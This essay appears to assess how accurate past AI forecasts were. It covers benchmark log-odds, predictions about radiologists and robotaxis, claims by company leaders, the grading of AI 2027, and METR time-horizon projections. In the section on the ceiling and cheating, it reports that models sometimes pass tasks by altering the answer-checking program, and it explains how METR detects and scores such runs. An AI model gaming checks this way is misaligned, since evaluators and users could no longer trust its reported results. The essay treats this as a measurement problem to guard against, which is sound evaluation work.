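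Forecasters also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Most benchmarks have a few easy tasks, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models improve steadily, their scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped curve. Log-odds turn an ideal curve of this kind into a straight line. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are:

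ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a rise in score from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, which Todd says he failed to appreciate in his early forecasts. A score of 2% has log-odds of ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.89, and a score of 4% has −3.18, a difference of 0.71. Going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 0.20.

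A model line that starts at 2% and repeats the 0.71 step nine times reaches 93%. Someone who saw the first rise and added two points each time would expect only 20%.

FrontierMath shows both the value of this method and its weakness. If the top score went from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, repeating that step in log-odds gives about 96% for the end of 2026, close to the 94% that AI had reached by September. But o3 had scored 24% around the time of the survey. Starting from 24%, the same method gives about 60%. One model release changes the answer by 36 points, so a forecaster should use several years of results if they exist.

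Log-odds don't explain every miss. On MATH in 2022, the forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% was a step of 0.67 in log-odds, while the actual step was 2.61, nearly four times as large, and no choice of scale would have fixed that. Assuming an S-curve can also make forecasts too high. Some AI Digest respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part of its curve and would soon reach about 90%, but the score stopped at 80.9%.

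### Forecasts that followed the trend

Two well-known long-range forecasts did better by assuming that trends in computing and capability would continue. One was *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what Kokotajlo got right, including chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents, and a largest training run in 2024 of around 5 × 10^25 calculations. His political and cultural predictions were much worse. The surge of AI propaganda was smaller than he had feared, the internet didn't split into ideological camps as he had expected, and he now says he was probably wrong that chatbots would change people's political views.

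In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly tenfold combined. By mid-2026 that had approximately held, and investment had grown even faster than he expected. His clearest miss was the claim that open models would fade, since by mid-2026 the best of them were perhaps only months behind the leading closed models. He also sketched $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that together in July, but neither did alone, so whether he was right depends on whether the figure meant one company's revenue or several companies' combined, which a resolution criterion would have specified. His best-known prediction, AGI by 2027, is still unresolved.

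People remember these two forecasts partly because so much of them came true, and there may be forgotten forecasts that also followed trends but were wrong. The 2022 tournament gives a fairer test because its organisers compared every participant with simple algorithms. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the group median did not clearly beat it either. However, many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours such an algorithm.

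### Whether this is only about benchmarks

Epoch notes that some people's whole job is to raise the SWE-bench Verified score. So perhaps forecasters were roughly right about useful ability but underestimated how much effort developers would put into the tests.

The mathematics results are evidence that models are not just memorising answers. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in July 2026 several AI systems got full marks. An open research problem has no answer for a model to memorise. But mathematics is unusually easy to train for, even when the problems are new, because so much of it can be checked.

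Revenue is stronger evidence because customers were paying for the product. Todd also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same difference between kinds of work. By August, AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics. She had given an 80% chance that an agent could organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and it was still unclear whether any could. She had given a 20% chance that one could organise a wedding for 100 guests, and agents were still far from able to do that. She acknowledges that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to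 specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

These errors justify raising cautious forecasts for 2027 to 2030 by a large amount for AI performance on checkable tasks and by a smaller amount for AI use at work. They give little reason to raise forecasts of GDP or job losses.

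## Where past forecasts of AI were too fast

Most forecasts of AI that were too fast were about it taking over whole jobs or working in the physical world. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still could not in 2026.

Simon had reason to be optimistic, because he and his colleagues had already written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. But those problems had complete rules and a clear goal, which most work lacks. A nurse has to notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, and nobody in 1965 could write down the rules for that. Simon seems to have underestimated how much of a job consists of skills like this, which people find too easy to mention.

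### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Radiologists were well paid and in demand a decade later. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Joshua Gans puts the figure at $520,000, which is still over 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so most of the increase was inflation, but pay didn't collapse. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

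Hinton was much closer to the truth about the technology. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but it also forecasts that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. Hinton wrongly predicted the future of the whole job from one of its subtasks. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. Gans adds that somebody has to choose the right model for each case, if one exists, and know what to ask it.

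Law also slows adoption. Gans cites an argument that demand for radiologists has continued partly because of regulation, including requirements that apply when a developer retrains a model. Liability is another obstacle, because a hospital that lets software read scans alone still needs someone to take responsibility for a missed tumour.

If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have been short of radiologists from about 2021, because a new American doctor needs about five years to become one.

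### Driverless cars

Two forecasts by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, did not come true. In October 2016 he said one of the company's cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis (self-driving taxis) in 2020.

Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the fleet Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla had 1,302 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles in November, five more than Waymo. But as Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) points out, a registered vehicle may not be in service, and the register doesn't show whether a safety worker rides along.

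Forecasters underestimated the difficulty of rare cases. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own figure for human drivers in the areas where it operates, which is 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. At that rate, a person driving the 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York has about a 99% chance of avoiding such a crash. So even if Musk's demonstration had succeeded, it would have been almost no evidence that the car was safe.

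A simple statistical rule shows how much driving a company needs. If a car has no injury crashes in N miles, the upper 95% limit on its crash rate is about 3/N. To rule out a rate worse than the human one, N has to satisfy:

3 / N < 3.77 / 1,000,000

This gives N > 796,000, or about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Deaths are much rarer, so testing for them takes far more driving. A major change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

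Waymo now has that evidence. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human drivers used for comparison. These are the company's own figures. They cover five cities, so they don't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

The physical roll-out took longer still. Waymo needs remote operators to help cars in difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain them (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, 2026). It also sends out cars with human drivers to map a new city before it opens a service there. Even a successful service has costs that better driving software won't remove. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California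 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

Robotaxis may still become common. Waymo was providing more than half a million paid rides a week across 15 cities by September. Unnamed people told the news site Semafor that the company aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. These are plans at best. To meet the 2027 target, the fleet would have to double about every six months, and to meet the 2026 target, it would have to double in little more than two months.

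### What company leaders said

Leaders of AI companies have made better forecasts than Hinton or Musk, at least about software over short periods. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to set the conditions and goals, though he thought AI would eventually do that too (Fortune, 2025).

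Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) takes the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code, and concludes that the company hadn't reached 90% after seven months. The share depends on what counts as writing. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Redwood thought the share was "probably closer to 90% than 50%" counting any code that AI had helped with.

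Anthropic's listing documents put the figure above 90% for September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. The company therefore passed 90% between seven and 18 months after it was made, if the two measures are comparable. Amodei was too early, but much closer than most people expected. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes marking the prediction in a calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later, but concludes that Amodei's main fault was oversimplifying. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had publicly estimated only 20% to 30%, which was much too low for Anthropic, though perhaps not for ordinary firms.

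In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This forecast is harder to grade because he said "may" and gave no threshold for a material change, but it seems right about programmers and early for most other workers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. General-purpose agents that book trips or order food struggled to find users.

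Amodei made a stronger prediction at Davos in January 2026. AI Productivity reports that he thought AI was six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months aren't quite over, but the prediction looks too fast. In September, OpenAI's researchers still stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that their agents completed successfully.

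Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18, or one to three times as long. Amodei's 90% prediction fits this range if we use the longer of his two estimates, six months, since the real wait was between 1.2 and three times that. It could have been six times his shorter estimate of three months.

This is one writer's summary of 18 months of predictions, so it doesn't justify reading every forecast of three years as nine. AI company leaders can see their own unreleased models, which helps them predict the next few months but probably helps much less with 2030. They also have products to sell and money to raise, though a strong interest in the outcome doesn't make a prediction wrong. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress in mathematics.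 The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is useful here because its authors made many dated predictions and then graded them in public. Others had started grading them sooner. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* appeared in July 2025, only about 13% of the way to the story's date for fully self-improving AI.

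*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project grades its own forecast, gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading AI company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six to seven months. Dividing the first period by the second gives a pace between roughly 0.3 and 0.5. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, later gave the project's figure as 0.44 in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts.

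The project grouped its predictions into categories, such as compute and revenue, and combined the categories. Depending on the method, this gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, and the authors settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a faster result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%:

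(7 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.53) / 15 ≈ 0.75

The authors preferred the category average because they didn't want compute to dominate. That seems right, since they are mainly unsure what a given amount of compute will achieve. But the choice of average moved the result by up to 26 percentage points, more than most of the news in those nine months could have.

Uplift, or how many times more work people get done with AI than without it, fell furthest behind the forecast. The project estimated that uplift in AI software research had grown at 17% of the forecast pace, mainly because *AI 2027* had started from too high a value. It came out before METR released the results of a trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

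A wrong starting value can make progress look much slower than it was. In a made-up example, the story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.24. Uplift has gained only 0.04 of the expected 0.20 when measured from the story's starting value, a pace of 20%. It has gained 0.19 when measured from the true starting value, a pace of 95%. Kokotajlo made the same point on Second Thoughts, where he said the slope was close to what they had expected but the whole line was lower. He is right about the slope, though a lower line still means that any given level of uplift arrives later.

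Progress on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was also well behind the forecast. The story predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. For METR's 80% time horizon, the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

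By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%. The increase partly reflected rapid growth in AI company revenue and valuations. But the forecasters had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and split uplift into separate figures for public and internal AI, so the change is not a pure measure of acceleration. Their biggest error was now in predicting public concern about AI, which they measured with a survey they suspected was a poor choice. They had also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of it.

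The authors convert a pace into a date by stretching the time since publication. Their example is the automated coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The story reaches it around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication in early April 2025 (2025.25). At 75% of the pace:

2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

That is mid-2027. At 90% the date is about March 2027, and at 60% it is early 2028.

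This calculation assumes that the rest of the story will unfold as described, apart from its timing. The first version, at 65%, stretched the story's year of explosive progress to run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff then moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection, arguing that *AI 2027* combines two stories. AI first improves steadily until early 2027, then suddenly takes over most office work, and success in predicting the first part doesn't show that the second will follow. The grades so far mostly test the first part. Lifland expects evidence about the second to appear before very powerful AI does, though he thinks people will need to interpret it carefully.

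### Correcting a new forecast

Together with the forecasts that were too slow, these errors suggest that different quantities need different corrections. The sizes of the corrections below are judgements, and they apply only to forecasts that don't already include them.

| Quantity | Correction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on checkable tasks | Earlier; start from the faster trend since 2024 | Repeated misses on mathematics and coding, though some 2025 survey medians were about right |
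| AI company revenue | Higher, but by less than the past errors | 2025 revenue beat forecasts by between 11% and 90% |
| Company leaders' short-term claims about software | Multiply the wait by one to three | Todd's review; Amodei's 90% prediction |
| Physical, regulated or whole-job automation | Later; at least double the wait and allow for much longer delays | Simon, Hinton and Musk |

The revenue correction should be smaller than the past errors because fast growth gets harder to sustain from a larger base. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but it now uses a rate of five to seven times a year and expects a slowdown soon.

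A single claim may need two of these corrections. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that AI will replace tax preparers within two years. A forecaster could accept the end of 2028, or an earlier date, for AI that matches professionals on a set of test returns. The forecaster could then double the wait, to the end of 2030, for firms to rely on AI without a preparer checking the work. The number of preparers might not fall sharply until later, if at all.

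The evidence for moving some forecasts later is thin. The forecasts by Simon, Hinton and Musk are famous because they were wrong, so they aren't a fair sample. The reasons for the delays are more convincing than the number of cases, since any company that automates dangerous work has to deal with rare accidents and the law. Lifland's experience also supports some caution. His 2025 model gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for things the model had left out, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

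Other scorecards cover too few predictions to support strong conclusions. The State of AI Report graded its ten predictions for 2025 as two hits, three misses and five partial successes, so its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how much the partial successes count. The editors grade their own predictions and tell readers to be suspicious of the partial successes. Epoch AI argues that having overshot in 2025 shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much.

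For 2027 to 2030, the safest correction for physical and regulated work is to give late dates more probability without ruling out early ones. Robotaxis will provide an early test. If Waymo has 20,000 cars in service by the end of 2027, doubling the wait would be too pessimistic for robotaxis from then on, though it could still be right for radiology.

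## Projecting capability from measured trends

Most forecasters base their projections for software work on METR's time horizon. It is measured in hours of skilled human work, a scale with no maximum, and for years it grew at a fairly steady rate. But METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its hardest tasks, and the best models reached that limit in 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

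*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR first times people on each task, paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

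METR then gives the same tasks to a model. It sets up the harness on a few practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, within a limit on time and text. Each task has success criteria that a program can check.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve has this form:

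p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

The fit chooses a and b to match the model's results. The curve crosses 50% where a − b log₂ t equals zero, so the 50% horizon is:

H = 2^(a/b)

For a made-up model with a = 5.6 and b = 0.8, H is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The curve gives this model a 69% chance of completing a 64-minute task and a 31% chance of completing a 256-minute one. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than H.

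GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks near that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Errors in the human times

The human completion times are the weakest part of the method. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is far too small and drawn from its own contacts, and that the tasks are too contrived to support many conclusions about the economy. METR itself thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need, and compares its testers to new hires or freelancers.

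In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

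The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor c only shifts the trend line up or down:

log₂(cH) = log₂ c + log₂ H

The slope, which sets the doubling time, stays the same, so a forecaster can trust the rate of growth more than the level. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a predicted date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

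Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### The ceiling and cheating

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said it would have to build much longer tasks.

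*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ran out. On 8 May, just over three months after enlarging the set, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

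A time-horizon estimate can depend heavily on the tasks a model fails. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model answers without writing out any reasoning, a much harder condition than METR's. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The analysis then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, even though Astra's actual answers were the same.

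Cheating also makes the results less certain. A model may pass without doing the task, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers check before deciding whether to change the scores.

The way cheating attempts are scored can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks of about 16 hours, with 24 honest successes, 18 honest failures and 18 cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if METR excludes them. The first choice would put the 50% horizon below 16 hours, and the other two would put it above. Counting cheats as failures seems the best choice for a forecast of useful work, though a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The treatment used should be specified in any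 resolution criterion based on METR's figures.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement.

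METR needed the longer tasks to get past the ceiling, because they give models more chances to fail. But if the task lengths are estimates, a systematic error in them would affect the newest models much more than the old ones, and so change the measured growth rate. METR notes in the report's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasters have used several doubling times for the horizon. METR first estimated seven months, and Newsroom America gives four months for the plot before the November update. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the January revision that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

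### Projecting the horizon forward

If the doubling time stays constant, the formula for a future horizon is:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The projected horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The starting value here is 16 hours in March 2026, the limit of what METR could measure when the Mythos preview appeared. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles three times in the 21 months to December 2027 and reaches 128 hours. With a doubling time of four months it reaches about 610 hours, and with 3.6 months about 910 hours.

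In 40-hour weeks, these are roughly three, 15 and 23 weeks of work. Shortening the doubling time slightly, from four months to 3.6, adds nearly two months of human work to the projection.

The starting value should be as recent as possible, so that an error in the doubling time has fewer months to compound. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Todd's estimate that the most powerful models in late 2026 could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 35 hours in November 2026, the same three doubling times give about 127, 330 and 430 hours for December 2027. The slowest projection is almost unchanged, but the fastest falls by more than half.

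Todd inferred his estimate from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than measuring it directly, and what it implies about the trend depends heavily on the success rate. If 35 hours is a 50% horizon, it is up from 16 hours eight months earlier, a doubling about every seven months, which would be a return to the old slow trend. If it is an 80% horizon, it is up from the Mythos preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, a doubling every 2.3 months. Someone who confused the two rates could therefore conclude that progress had slowed sharply or sped up sharply.

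It's also unclear what a horizon of 910 hours would mean. METR doesn't count a task as long if it can easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. To time one 910-hour task, METR would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for more than five months, and it would need several such people to get a good average. Most projects of that size also involve a team, so there may be no typical completion time for one person working alone.

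A projection of 910 hours is therefore best read as "far harder than anything METR has timed", not as a sign that a company could hand any five-month project to an AI. Shorter thresholds give more useful forecasts. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. The horizon would pass 167 hours around spring 2027 if it doubles every four months or less, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

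### Comparing the horizon with the ECI

The ECI covers many more kinds of test than METR's software tasks, so its trend depends less on any one kind. At 14 points a year, the top score would rise from 173 at the end of 2026 to 187 at the end of 2027 and 229 at the end of 2030. Naam uses a ratio of about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months, which supports the four-month estimate much better than the seven-month one.

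The latest scores may reflect a faster rate. The best score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 173 in late 2026, a gain of 23 points in about 15 months, or 18 points a year. But an error of up to three points in the newer score could make the rate anywhere from 16 to 21 points a year. Records also tend to arrive in jumps, so the rate depends on how recently a strong model came out.

The time horizon and the ECI can differ on whether progress is accelerating even when both are accurate, because doubling the horizon doesn't always take the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling takes the same improvement. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 by improving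 a little, while going from 30 minutes to five hours took much more. If models improved at a steady rate on the ECI, their horizons would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

By Lee's figures, the doubling time instead fell after 2024. The best horizon went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling every 6.3 months. It then reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months, although this second stretch should have been harder. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the doubling time was 4.8 months. This is good evidence that progress on software sped up after 2024, though it depends on just three models.

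The measured trend also depends on which models are included. The frontier trend uses the best score from any developer, so it shows how fast the whole industry is moving. A single company's scores can rise faster because it is catching up, which Naam thinks explains much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic's public models alone could show one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this reading fails once internal models are included. A forecast of what customers will be able to buy should use only released models.

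Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Claiming that AI is speeding up requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Epoch designed the ECI to have this property, but that doesn't prove it does. Lewis's objection seems right for any claim that AI in general is accelerating. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast that METR will report an 80% horizon above eight hours by a certain date, because that forecast depends only on the number METR reports.

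### How quickly tests wear out

A forecaster can't choose one benchmark in 2026 and use it until 2030. The top FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, and any errors in the answer key may make the last six points unattainable.

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027, let alone 2035, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. According to the post, the time horizon gets around this by putting results from different tests on one scale. That works only while someone keeps adding harder tasks, and METR's own set ran out of sufficiently hard ones about a year after the first version.

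The usual solution is to link tests together through models scored on both the old test and the new one, as the ECI does. But each link adds some error, and a poor link can make progress seem to jump when only the test has changed. If each test lasts about two years, a forecast to the end of 2030 needs at least two links that don't exist yet.

A forecaster writing a question about 2030 should specify what will replace its measure if that measure is no longer used. The question could be about "METR's main published 80% horizon, on whatever set of tasks METR then uses", with a rule for resolving it if METR stops publishing one. The forecaster should also widen the range to allow for a change of method. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its earlier values.

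### Straight, accelerating and flattening trends

A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR found that this exponential trend fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbolic one, which heads towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-curve fit for now. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth will stop.

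This is a good argument against fitting an S-curve but a weak argument that growth won't slow, since most growing things look exponential until they meet a limit. The case for extrapolating a straight line is mainly that it has predicted well so far, though its forecasts have been slightly too low. In January 2026, a trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. In early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

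The case for faster-than-exponential growth is that each doubling of task length may need less new skill than the last. Someone who can plan and correct a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month project, while the step from one minute to two may involve learning something quite new. AI could also shorten the doubling time by helping with AI research.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is:

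T = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

By December 2027 this gives about seven doublings and a horizon of roughly 2,100 hours. T never exceeds 40 months, so the formula reaches an infinite horizon in July 2029. That could make sense in principle, if longer tasks stopped being harder for the model. But a small change to the 10% moves the date by years, and nobody has measured that number well.

*AI 2027* used a trend of this kind, and the early evidence was against it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's accelerating line reached four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times as long. But the comparison used the faulty published graph, and the Mythos preview passed three hours within months, so the line was early but not unreasonable.

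The argument for flattening is that developers got the recent gains by greatly increasing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase the amount fiftyfold by moving to 50%. After that, it can at most double that amount unless its total computing power grows. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power.

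Each version starts from 16 hours in March 2026. In the flattening version, that figure doubles every 3.6 months until December 2026 and every seven months after that.

| Trend | December 2027 | December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, doubling every 7 months | 128 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Flattening, from 3.6 to 7 months | 300 hours | 10,500 hours |
| Straight, doubling every 4 months | 610 hours | 310,000 hours |
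| Straight, doubling every 3.6 months | 910 hours | 930,000 hours |
| Accelerating, each doubling 10% shorter | 2,100 hours | No finite value |

The estimates in the 2027 column vary widely but are usable. A forecaster could use a central doubling time of four months, with a range of three to seven months to cover all five results. The ECI supports the middle of that range. Flattening deserves more weight than the poor record of such predictions suggests, because it has a specific cause that forecasters can watch for.

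The 310,000 hours in the 2030 column equal 155 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year, and no experiment could check a horizon that long. For dates after 2028, it makes more sense to forecast the ECI or when the horizon will pass a month of work, and to keep separate branches for the steady, flattening and accelerating trends instead of averaging them.

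## Converting test scores into reliability on real work

A forecast of useful work needs to use the time horizon at a success rate above 50%, because few employers would rely on someone who got half their tasks wrong. It also needs to allow for the difference between a prepared test and an ordinary request from a colleague.

### From 50% to the rate a job needs

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in late 2025, depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

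Those two points are enough to reconstruct METR's logistic curve. In log-odds the curve is a straight line, so its slope is the change in log-odds divided by the change in the natural logarithm of task length. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and 1.386 at 80%, which gives:

b = 1.386 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.58

The horizon in minutes at any success rate p is then:

H(p) = 289 × e^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

This gives about 7 minutes at a 90% success rate and about 2 minutes at 95%. So a user who could tolerate one failure in 20 could have trusted a "five-hour" model with about two minutes of work.

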